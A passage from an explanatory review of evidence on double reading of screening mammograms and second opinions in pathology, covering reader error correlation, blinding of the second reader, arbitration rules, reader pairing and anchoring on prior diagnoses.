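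If common training has the same effect on radiologists, readers with different training should catch more of what radiologists miss. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) provides some evidence for this. Two radiographers and then two radiologists read 106,093 Dutch film mammograms, and the radiologists did not know the radiographers' opinion. One radiologist alone had a sensitivity of 63.9%. Adding a second radiologist raised it to 68.6%, while adding the two radiographers instead would have raised it to 75.2%.

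Training is not the only possible explanation. The radiographers flagged more women, so the share of women referred would have risen from 1.24% to 1.96%, compared with 1.36% with a second radiologist. The second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, though instructed to decide before looking. By the same calculation as before, the two radiologists' misses had a correlation of about 0.79, compared with 0.54 in the later, blinded series. Some of that difference may be because second readers followed the first verdict, but the later series also used digital images and a different rule for disagreements.

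### The trial that changed the reading order

Tiredness could also make two readers miss the same cancers. In England, both readers work through mammograms in batches, normally in the same order. If attention fades towards the end of a batch, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. The second reader could start from the other end at no extra cost, so that the mammograms one reader reaches when tired are read by the other when fresh.

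The CO-OPS trial tested this idea in 46 English centres, where 360 readers examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues report in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that a typical batch held 35 women. For each batch, the trial randomly assigned the second reader to use either the same order as the first reader or the reverse.

| | Same order | Reverse order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
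|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no significant difference to any of the three. The interval for detection runs from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women to four more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not an improvement of a few per cent.

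This seems to be because the readers' attention did not fade within a batch. NIHR Evidence, a service of Britain's National Institute for Health Research, reports that individual readers recalled fewer women towards the end of a batch but found cancers at the same rate. This finding covers batches of up to about 40 mammograms. Some readers read up to 26 batches in a day, and reversing the order within each batch would not protect against tiredness that builds up over many hours.

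### Third, fourth and ninth readers

Each new reader catches a smaller share of the cancers still undetected, because those the earlier readers missed are harder to find. If readers' errors were independent, that share would stay the same. In Karssemeijer and Hupse's study, detection in non-dense breasts rose from 68% with one reader to 74% with two, 77% with three and 78% with four. In dense breasts it rose from 57% to 64%, 67% and 69%. Duijm and colleagues estimated that acting on every flag from two radiologists and two radiographers would have given a sensitivity of 76.9%, only 1.7 percentage points more than with one radiologist and the same two radiographers.

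Larger groups can also use their extra verdicts to reduce false alarms. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 verdicts that 101 American radiologists had given separately on a test set of 182 mammograms. They drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and combined each group's verdicts without discussion. Under one rule, the group recalled a woman if a majority of its members would have. Under another, it recalled her if the share of members who flagged her mammogram reached a quorum, a threshold set in advance using other mammograms from the set.

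On average, a single radiologist found 76.2% of the cancers and flagged 33.6% of the women without cancer. With a suitable quorum, groups of five found 86.1% of the cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. With a stricter quorum, they found about as many cancers as one radiologist but flagged only 22.6% of the women without cancer. Groups also outperformed their own best member, but the gains levelled off at about nine readers.

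These improvements are smaller than they would have been if the readers' errors were independent. Five independent readers with the same average rates, deciding by simple majority, would find about 91% of the cancers while flagging only 21% of the healthy women. The measured rates also come from a test set, and radiologists may read differently when no patient is waiting for the result. The false-alarm rate of 33.6% is many times what European screening programmes accept.

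A majority vote can even make readers more likely to miss the hardest cases. If 60% of readers would miss a particular cancer, one reader misses it 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee describe the same effect in software, where adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely on an input that most programs get wrong. Under the either-reader rule, five readers would miss this cancer only 8% of the time, but they would raise far more false alarms.

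Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by calling in more readers only when the first two disagree, which would make arbitration more like a vote.

### Strong readers, weak readers and pairs

Readers differ a great deal, although the discussion so far has treated them as interchangeable. A cancer that one reader misses may be fairly obvious to another. The eight radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' series had individual sensitivities between 51.5% and 75.0%. Two of them, dedicated breast radiologists who also supervised quality assurance, made 25 of the 37 detections that were due only to the second reader. The number of months a radiologist had spent reading screening mammograms was unrelated to how many cancers they found, though all eight were already experienced. Radiologists who referred more women tended to have higher sensitivity.

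A weak second reader can do harm. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a study by Kurvers and colleagues that used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They combined the doctors' separate judgements either by majority or by adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. A group outperformed its best member only if its members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor did better alone. With two doctors, this can happen because the confidence rule replaces the stronger doctor's correct diagnosis with the weaker one's wrong diagnosis whenever the weaker doctor is more confident.

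In screening, the harm a weak second reader does also depends on how disagreements are resolved. The second reader can cast doubt on a colleague's correct flag only if disagreements go to discussion or arbitration.

A screening programme cannot have its two best radiologists read every mammogram, but it can choose how to pair the readers it has. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) studied pairing using 3.6 million screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They classified readers by whether they found many or few cancers and whether they flagged many or few women, then compared random pairing with six ways of pairing similar or opposite readers.

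None of the six strategies for pairing readers was significantly better or worse than random pairing. Across the whole programme, they gave between 8.9 and 9.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 9.1 for random pairs. In England, pairs of two high-detection readers flagged more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 and pairs of two low-detection readers fewer than 7.6, but every strong pair leaves weaker readers to work together elsewhere.

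*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (2024) used a statistical model of individual readers and found that pairing those with similar false-positive rates reduced false positives without a significant loss of detected cancers. This is probably because two readers who both flag many cases will often flag the same healthy woman, which gives the programme one false alarm instead of two.

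Even when a second reader finds few extra cancers, having one makes a woman's result depend less on which reader she gets. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (2021) that combining five experts' verdicts by majority reduced the variation in sensitivity by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis, 54% in skin cancer diagnosis and 41% in fingerprint analysis. Pairing readers has a similar but smaller effect. In Duijm and colleagues' series, the gap between the highest and lowest sensitivity among radiologists was 23.5 percentage points when they read alone and 15 points when they read with a colleague.

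## Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

A second reader who can see the first verdict tends to repeat it. In a Dutch programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, showing the second reader the first verdict reduced the number of cancers detected. In English centres that arbitrated disagreements, showing it was associated with more recalls but no measurable drop in cancers detected. Much of the difference comes from these different rules for handling disagreements.

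### Alliterative error

Radiologists call this kind of conformity alliterative error or alliterative bias, a term Cooper and colleagues trace to Smith's 1967 monograph *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. If one radiologist misses an abnormality, or makes too much of a harmless one, the next to interpret the image may repeat the mistake, as alliteration repeats a sound. Smith's explanation was that radiologists read the earlier report before making up their minds and then side with their colleague. They can also repeat their own earlier mistakes this way.

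*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, a 2023 case report, describes a patient whose three successive chest X-rays all showed the same round structure. It was clearly visible, but each time the radiologist apparently dismissed it as unimportant. The case report attributes the first mistake to poor judgement and, more tentatively, the other two to alliterative bias.

But a repeated mistake is weak evidence of copying, because people often make the same mistake independently. To measure conformity, researchers need to compare second readers who can see the first verdict with second readers who cannot, on similar cases. Cooper and colleagues found only one earlier study that had directly compared the two in a breast screening programme.

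### Alternate months in the Netherlands

That study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), followed 87,487 digital mammograms taken in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011. The programme switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month, so gradual changes in equipment or experience should have affected both about equally. It used the either-reader rule throughout. Over the next two years, the researchers collected follow-up test results and counted interval cancers.

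| | Blinded | Non-blinded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False recalls | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found at screening was not. Sensitivity gives a clearer result because it also counts interval cancers, which fell as the cancers found at screening rose. Together, the two kinds of cancer came to 8.9 per 1,000 women in blinded months and 8.6 in non-blinded months, so the two groups had about the same rate of cancer, and blinded readers found more of it at screening.

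Blinding led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women, or about four false recalls for each extra cancer. That is fewer than the 6.5 false recalls per extra cancer for the second reader as a whole in the later Dutch series. If a second reader is worth the false recalls to a programme under the either-reader rule, blinding should therefore be worth them too.

Some of the extra recalls led to biopsies. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, counted core needle biopsies, which remove a thin cylinder of tissue, in the same women. Biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 6.0 per 1,000 screens in non-blinded months to 7.5 in blinded months, and those guided by X-ray rose from 6.6 to 8.1. Among women who turned out not to have cancer, each type rose by 1.2 per 1,000, which makes between two and three extra benign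 biopsies for each extra cancer found. The share of biopsies that found cancer did not differ significantly between blinded and non-blinded months.

### Adding an arbitrator to the Dutch readings

The Dutch team also used 84,927 of the same mammograms to examine what an arbitrator would have done. A third radiologist reviewed the disputed cases retrospectively and decided which women to recall. Because the programme had recalled all the women with disputed results, the team knew which of the women the arbitrator dismissed had cancer, which cannot be determined from English records.

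In one version, the arbitrator decided every disagreement, and in the other, Klompenhouwer and colleagues' rule described earlier, only those over weak suspicions, coded BI-RADS 0. The table combines Klompenhouwer and colleagues' figures with those Cooper and colleagues quote for the first version.

| Disagreements | Second reader | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Programme sensitivity |
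|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All recalled | Blinded | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| All recalled | Non-blinded | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Weak suspicions arbitrated | Blinded | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Weak suspicions arbitrated | Non-blinded | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
| All arbitrated | Blinded | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| All arbitrated | Non-blinded | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

When every disagreement was arbitrated, blinded reading no longer produced more recalls than non-blinded reading. Its advantage in sensitivity shrank from about seven percentage points to about three. Arbitrators discarded more correct flags under blinded reading because they had more disputed cases to decide.

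The table also shows that arbitration is a better way to limit false recalls than showing the second reader the first verdict. Non-blinded reading without arbitration recalled 2.8% of women and had a sensitivity of 76.0%. Blinded reading with arbitration of weak suspicions would have recalled the same share, with a sensitivity of 81.2%. Both methods remove some of the second reader's flags, but an arbitrator looks at the disputed mammogram before deciding, whereas a second reader who defers to the first may never flag it. However, the arbitrated figures come from simulations, in which no patient was waiting for the result.

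### A million women in England

Cooper and colleagues studied blinding in a working programme that arbitrates disagreements. The 1,119,191 women in their study came from the CO-OPS trial, which assigned only the order of reading and left blinding to the centres and their staff. The first reader chose the blinding setting in the software, and the second could change it. Of the 43 centres in the analysis, 14 blinded more than 95% of their second readings, 23 blinded fewer than 5%, and the other six used a mixture.

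| | Blinded | Non-blinded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Flagged by the first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Flagged by the second reader | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Cooper and colleagues looked for conformity by comparing how second readers responded to each first verdict, using a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and between centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time when blinded to the first verdict and 74.7% when not. When the first reader passed her, the second flagged her 2.33% of the time when blinded and 2.32% when not. So English second readers seem to have followed some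 of the first readers' recalls, but the study found no sign that they followed passes.

That fits the almost identical sensitivities. Cooper and colleagues counted interval cancers for three years after each screen, and their estimates are precise to within about one percentage point, so a gap as large as the Dutch one would have been obvious.

Readers probably differ in how readily they follow a colleague. In the Scottish service covered by *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers don't see the first opinion unless they choose to. The study measured agreement in 81 pairings of 11 readers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was higher when the first reader had more years of experience than the second, and lower when the second had more.

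It mattered whether the senior or the junior reader read first, which suggests that junior second readers deferred to senior colleagues. The order should not have mattered if experienced readers simply gave more consistent verdicts. The records did not show who had looked at the first opinion, so the evidence for deference is indirect.

### The same copying under two rules

The effect of copying depends on which verdict the second reader copies and how the programme handles disagreements. In the invented example of 1,000 women from earlier sections, when the second reader copies nothing, the programme recalls 55 women and finds 10 cancers under the either-reader rule. With arbitration, it recalls 38 women and finds the same 10 cancers.

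Suppose the second reader can now see the first verdicts and goes along with recalling five healthy women they would otherwise have cleared. Under the either-reader rule, the same women are recalled as before, because the first reader's flag was already enough. Under arbitration, the five cases are no longer disputed, so the women go straight to recall. If the arbitrator would have returned four of them to routine screening, the programme now recalls 42 women instead of 38.

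Suppose instead that the second reader would have flagged five mammograms, one of them from a woman with cancer, but goes along with the first reader's decision to pass them. Under the either-reader rule, the programme recalls five fewer women and misses the cancer. Under arbitration it also misses the cancer, because no arbitrator looks at a mammogram that both readers have passed. But it recalls only two fewer women if the arbitrator would have dismissed three of the five flags.

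| | Either-reader rule | Arbitration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing copied | 55 recalled, 10 cancers | 38 recalled, 10 cancers |
| Five recalls copied | 55 recalled, 10 cancers | 42 recalled, 10 cancers |
| Five passes copied | 50 recalled, 9 cancers | 36 recalled, 9 cancers |

The Dutch programme had fewer recalls and lower sensitivity in non-blinded months, which matches the bottom row of the either-reader column. The English centres had more recalls and unchanged sensitivity, matching the middle row of the arbitration column. Under arbitration, copying a recall can even prevent a missed cancer, because the readers then agree and the case doesn't go to an arbitrator who would have dismissed it.

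So the two studies are compatible, but the rule alone does not reconcile them, because a cancer is missed under either rule when the second reader copies the first reader's mistaken pass. English sensitivity held up because second readers there did not copy passes, and the arithmetic does not explain why they didn't.

Dutch second readers apparently followed the first verdict both when it was to recall a woman and when it was not. In the mammograms used for the arbitration studies, the readers had disagreed about 830 of the 1,452 women recalled in blinded months, when the second reader could not see the first verdict, and about only 346 of the 1,188 recalled in non-blinded months. Per 1,000 women screened, recalls on which both readers agreed rose from about 14 in blinded months to 20 in non-blinded months, while total recalls fell from about 34 to 28. If first readers flagged equally many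 women in both kinds of month, second readers who could see the first verdict endorsed about six recalls per 1,000 that they would otherwise have rejected, and withheld about five flags per 1,000 that they would otherwise have raised. Only the withheld flags affected who came back for tests.

The difference may be partly due to what happened when only the second reader flagged a woman. In the Netherlands, that reader sent her for tests on their own authority, whereas in England they only asked for a third opinion, which is easier to do when in doubt. Seniority may also have played a part. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers performed better than first readers whether blinded or not, and suspect that senior staff more often read second. If the Scottish pattern holds in England, senior readers would be less inclined to defer. Neither explanation has been tested, and seniority does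 not explain why the English readers still followed recalls.

### Differences between the English centres

The Dutch programme compared the same service with itself in alternate months. The English comparison is mostly between centres that blinded the second reader and centres that did not, and those centres may have differed in other ways. Their first readers certainly differed, flagging 2.6 fewer women per 1,000 where the second reader was blinded, even though a first reader has no earlier verdict to copy. That difference is larger than the 2.0 per 1,000 difference in final recall rates.

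Conformity could also produce a gap of that size. Without adjustment for age or centre, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. At the non-blinded centres' rate of first-reader recalls, that difference means about three women per 1,000 skipped arbitration. If arbitrators would have recalled 27% of them, as in Garnett's audit, conformity would have caused about two extra recalls per 1,000. The difference between first readers could account for nearly as many. We cannot tell from these figures how much each cause contributed to the gap.

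The higher positive predictive value is even harder to attribute to blinding. Of the women whom first readers flagged, 15.8% had a cancer found at screening where second readers were blinded and 14.5% where they were not. That relative difference of about 9% is slightly larger than the 8% in the final figures, so the blinded centres were already ahead before any second reader looked at the images. Among women whom second readers flagged, the relative difference was about 11%, so conformity may have had some effect.

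Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the blinded centres may have had more experienced staff or served different populations. They also suggest that first readers might read differently if they know a colleague will see their verdict. If so, blinding would cause part of the difference between first readers.

The six centres that used both settings allow a fairer comparison. Among the 179,573 women at these centres, the odds of recall were about 12% lower under blinded reading. But the readers chose the setting, and those who prefer to read blinded may recall fewer women anyway. Neither team randomly assigned individual cases to blinded or non-blinded reading, although researchers have done this with pathologists.

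The evidence that second readers in England copied the first reader's recalls is stronger than the evidence that this harmed the programme. Second readers in the non-blinded centres did not flag more of the women whom the first reader had passed. They probably would have if they had just been more inclined to flag mammograms in general.

### The case for showing the first verdict

Earlier European guidance recommended blinding the second reader to the first verdict. The European Commission now recommends double reading without specifying whether it should be blinded, and suggests formal blinding only for research. Its panel noted that the readers in one of the accuracy studies it relied on were not truly blinded, which would tend to make a second reader look less useful than they are.

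Convenience used to be a strong argument for non-blinded reading. When Dutch radiologists still read mammograms on film, Duijm and colleagues considered full blinding too complex for everyday practice. They expected blinded reading to follow the move to digital mammography, because the computer would record each reader's verdict automatically. The argument is weak where software can hide the first verdict, as it can in England.

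Non-blinded reading might also be faster, but Cooper and colleagues measured verdicts and outcomes, not how readers worked, so their study offers no evidence on this. A reading takes well under a minute, so halving that time would save only about five to seven hours per 1,000 women. A second reader who spent half as long on each mammogram would probably be looking less carefully.

The studies show less work for arbitrators when the second reader knows the first verdict. English readers disagreed about 3.57% of women when the second reader was blinded and 3.37% when not, a difference of two arbitrations per 1,000 women. In Scotland, a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4, although readers can agree for good or bad reasons. If the second reader avoids an arbitration by copying a false alarm, the programme saves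 a third reading but adds an appointment at the assessment clinic, which takes much longer.

A better argument is that the first reader's flag can draw attention to a doubtful spot, so a second reader might recognise a faint cancer they would otherwise have missed. The English figures are consistent with this. Of all the cancers found, second readers flagged 97.1% when they could see the first verdict and 96.2% when they could not. They may have recognised a few more cancers, or simply agreed with more flags. Either way, the programme gained little, since its overall detection rate was no higher. A flag also cannot direct the second reader to a cancer that the first reader overlooked.

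Under the either-reader rule, non-blinded reading had the benefit of reducing false recalls from 2.6% to 2.2%. But it also led the programme to miss more cancers, and the simulated arbitration suggests that the programme could have had equally few recalls while finding more cancers.

Finally, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* suggests that newly qualified readers could start as non-blinded second readers and learn from experienced colleagues. In the Scottish data, recall and detection rates did not differ significantly between pairs that agreed more and pairs that agreed less, so the study found no harm from deference. It could easily have missed such harm, because many pairs had read few mammograms and the researchers did not count interval cancers.

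A new reader could learn just as much by recording a verdict first and seeing the colleague's afterwards. They would then find out what they had missed, which is hard if they know the answer from the start. This order would also let any second reader look again at a spot the first had flagged. If the software kept the original verdict and any change, the service could count how often readers changed their minds and check whether they were right to. The Dutch, English and Scottish studies did not test this arrangement.

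## Second opinions in pathology: which cases, which expert, and what to disclose

Pathologists who know a colleague's diagnosis tend to shift towards it. The evidence for this is stronger than in mammography, because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial. But second opinions seem to improve accuracy about equally whether or not the second pathologist knows the first diagnosis. The choice of cases and the reviewer's training affect accuracy more.

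### Graded diagnoses and an expert yardstick

Unlike a screening mammogram, a biopsy usually gets a second reader only if someone decides it needs one. According to *The Driver Role of Pathologists in Endocrine Oncology*, pathologists usually ask for a second opinion because a disease is rare and a colleague knows it better, while clinicians ask when the diagnosis doesn't fit the rest of the patient's case. Patients can also ask for a second opinion.

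The second pathologist also has to choose from a range of diagnoses, not just decide whether to call someone back. Much of the research is on melanocytic lesions, growths of the skin's pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, sorted these lesions into five classes, each with a suggested treatment.

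| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Cut out a further margin of less than 5 mm |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | Margin of 5 mm to just under 1 cm |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm, and possibly further tests or treatment |

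A pathologist can grade a lesion too high or too low, and some mistakes matter much more than others. Grading a class II mole as class I probably won't harm the patient, but grading a class V melanoma as class III could.

Finding out who was right is also harder than in screening, because a biopsy may remove the whole abnormality and treatment changes what happens next. Researchers therefore compare pathologists with a panel of three experts, who first diagnose each case separately and then agree on an answer. In these studies, "misclassified" means that a pathologist disagreed with the panel.

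The panel's diagnosis is a reasonable standard for an obvious melanoma but a doubtful one for a moderately abnormal mole. Piepkorn and colleagues found that individual pathologists disagreed with the panel on 75% of class II lesions, usually by giving a lower grade. They point out that features such as size, symmetry and cell abnormality vary continuously, with no natural cut-off between classes. With disagreement this common, it is hard to say that every pathologist who differed from the panel was wrong.

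### Every case, chosen diagnoses or on request

No laboratory can have several people review every biopsy, so researchers have simulated different ways of choosing which ones get a second opinion. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation of breast histopathology* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) draws on diagnoses by 115 American pathologists, each of whom read 60 of 240 breast biopsies. They classified each biopsy as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) or invasive cancer. Piepkorn and colleagues did a similar study of skin lesions, in which 187 pathologists each diagnosed 48 of 240 lesions.

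Each pathologist worked alone. The researchers then combined the diagnoses by computer, using every possible group of three pathologists who had seen the same case. If a strategy called for a second opinion and it matched the first, that diagnosis stood. If the two differed, a third pathologist's diagnosis was added, and the final diagnosis was the majority's, or the middle one if all three disagreed. The table shows how often the final diagnosis differed from the expert panel's.

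| Cases that get a second opinion | Breast biopsies misclassified | Skin lesions misclassified |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| Only those first diagnosed as invasive cancer or invasive melanoma | 23.9% | 48.5% |

These rates are higher than in everyday work because both teams deliberately included many difficult cases. The differences between the rows are more useful than the rates themselves.

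Getting a second opinion on every case reduced errors the most, but getting one only when the first pathologist wanted it or policy required it achieved about five-sixths of that improvement in both studies. The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their breast diagnoses and 43% of their skin diagnoses. They evidently had a fair idea of when they needed help, but second opinions also reduced errors on breast biopsies that the first pathologist had not found difficult.

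Laboratory policies often don't require second opinions on the cases that pathologists misclassify most. Most American laboratories require one for invasive breast cancer, but fewer do for atypia. Single pathologists misclassified 3.9% of invasive cancers and 52.2% of atypia cases. For 71% of the breast biopsies on which pathologists wanted a second opinion, their own laboratory would not have required one. Elmore and colleagues do not dismiss reviewing invasive cancer, because its treatment is serious enough to justify extra care. But reviewing only those cases is unlikely to reduce errors much overall.

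Another drawback of reviewing only the most serious diagnoses is that a melanoma mistaken for a mole never reaches a reviewer, so review can correct only diagnoses that were too serious. When Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions only for lesions first diagnosed as class V, the share of all lesions graded too high fell from 6.3% to 4.7%, while the share graded too low rose from 41.6% to 43.3%. Among lesions that the panel considered class V, errors rose from 27.9% to 33.6%, because reviewers sometimes overturned a correct diagnosis of thick melanoma and never saw the melanomas that the first pathologist had graded too low. This supports Helliwell and Allen's suggestion that biopsies reported as free of cancer may sometimes deserve review more than those reported as cancer.

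A laboratory more worried about overtreatment might still choose to get second opinions on every initial diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. In the breast study, this cut the share of benign biopsies graded too high from 12.9% to 6.0%.

Second opinions on every skin lesion halved the share graded too high, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but left the share graded too low at about 42%. A majority vote preserves errors that most pathologists make, and most graded class II lesions lower than the panel did. Adding more pathologists therefore slightly raised the chance of grading these lesions too low, from 62.8% to 65.8%. More opinions will not settle a disagreement about where one class ends and the next begins. Piepkorn and colleagues suggest dropping distinctions that don't affect treatment.

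They also doubt that reviewing every skin lesion would be feasible or good value. More selective review may be better value. *Second-opinion strategy analyzed for cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes a model by Tosteson and colleagues, based on 187 pathologists' diagnoses of 240 cases. The model suggests that second opinions could raise accuracy and lower costs.

### What a specialist adds

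Piepkorn and colleagues also compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in diagnosing skin disease under the microscope. Where the next table lists a second opinion, every case gets one, and a third if the first two opinions disagree.

| First pathologist | Second opinion | Third opinion | Skin lesions misclassified |
|---|---|---|---:|
| General | None | None | 52.8% |
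| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Dermatopathologist | 46.0% |
| General | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 36.7% |

A dermatopathologist working alone did as well as a general pathologist backed by up to two dermatopathologists, and much better than a group of general pathologists. If a laboratory can recognise difficult skin biopsies in advance, sending them straight to a specialist may work better than adding a second generalist.

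Experience had a similar but smaller effect in the breast study. Working alone, pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week misclassified 21.5% of cases, compared with 26.4% for those who saw fewer. When every opinion came from the busier group, the rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest of the 12 strategies.

Some of the specialists' advantage may reflect habits they share with the three dermatopathologists whose panel defined the right answers in the skin study. MDedge's *Specialty-trained pathologists more likely to make higher-grade diagnoses for melanocytic lesions* describes research in which dermatopathologists gave more severe diagnoses than general pathologists. The researchers suspect that this contributes to the overdiagnosis of early melanoma. In Piepkorn and colleagues' data, too, dermatopathologists graded 9.7% of benign lesions too high, compared with 6.5% for general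 pathologists. If specialists tend to call too many lesions melanoma, a panel of specialists will do the same, and agreement with the panel will count as accuracy.

In both simulations, none of the pathologists knew what anyone else had diagnosed, but in real consultations the consultant usually knows the first diagnosis.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how knowing an earlier diagnosis affected 149 dermatopathologists. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one of five sets of 18 skin biopsies, 90 in all. In the first phase, the dermatopathologists diagnosed their 18 cases with no information about earlier diagnoses.

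At least a year later, the dermatopathologists received the same slides again. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, nobody told them they had seen the slides before. For a random selection of cases, they also saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis. It was a real diagnosis of that biopsy, but the researchers always picked one that was more or less severe than the reader's own first-phase diagnosis. For the remaining cases, they told the reader no earlier diagnosis was available.

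Those remaining cases are needed for comparison because pathologists often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists in the Setting of a Referral* cites an earlier study in which pathologists who diagnosed the same skin lesions twice were consistent only 67% of the time. The question is therefore whether pathologists changed their diagnoses in a given direction more often when a colleague's diagnosis pointed that way.

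Seeing a colleague's diagnosis swayed the readers. The table gives relative risks, with 95% intervals in brackets. A relative risk of 1 would mean that seeing the diagnosis made no difference. The breakdown by whether the reader was right the first time comes from MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*.

| Readings | Raising the grade after seeing a more severe diagnosis | Lowering the grade after seeing a less severe diagnosis |
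|---|---:|---:|
| All | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) |
| Reader's first diagnosis was correct | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) |
| Reader's first diagnosis was incorrect | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 readers would raise their grade without seeing a colleague's diagnosis. A relative risk of 1.52 means that about 30 would raise it after seeing a more severe one. The colleague's opinion would then have changed about ten diagnoses in 100, a substantial effect but far from automatic copying.

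Readers who had been right the first time were nearly twice as likely to switch to a wrong, more severe diagnosis if they were shown one. Elmore thinks more severe diagnoses had a stronger effect than milder ones because readers fear missing something. But the intervals for the two effects overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Before the trial, 31% of the dermatopathologists had said that first diagnoses did not influence them at all. MDedge reports that their relative risk of raising a grade was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who acknowledged some influence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups were almost equally likely to lower a grade. So a pathologist's belief that first diagnoses don't influence them is a poor reason not to blind them.

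### Why copying need not reduce accuracy

The trial shows that seeing a different diagnosis causes some pathologists to change theirs. The researchers randomised individual cases, so differences between laboratories or readers cannot explain the result, although they might in the English mammography data. But we cannot tell from the trial whether second opinions would be more accurate if all consultants were blinded.

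The reason is that the colleague's diagnosis always differed from the reader's first one. If the reader had been right, the colleague's diagnosis had to be wrong, so following it could only do harm. In practice, when the second pathologist would have reached the right diagnosis alone, the first will often have reached it too. When the second would have been wrong, seeing a correct first diagnosis may prevent the error.

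An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose two equally skilled pathologists, working separately, would disagree on 100 cases. Only the first is right on 40, only the second is right on another 40, and both are wrong on 20. If the second sees the first's diagnosis and adopts it in a quarter of the cases in each group, the second gains ten correct diagnoses and loses ten.

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*. The team, some of whom also worked on the trial, compared blinded and non-blinded opinions from experienced dermatopathologists on 100 skin biopsies. In the non-blinded version, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third reader saw both earlier diagnoses. The first diagnoses were not chosen to contradict the other readers. The final diagnosis was the majority's,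 or the middle one if all three differed.

| | One pathologist | Three, blinded | Three, non-blinded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final diagnosis matches the expert panel's | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three choose the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three choose the same class, among cases where the final diagnosis is wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Accuracy was practically the same with and without blinding, including on the 45 most difficult cases. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. The comparison was also not randomised, because the researchers assembled the blinded groups from an earlier study with different, slightly less experienced pathologists.

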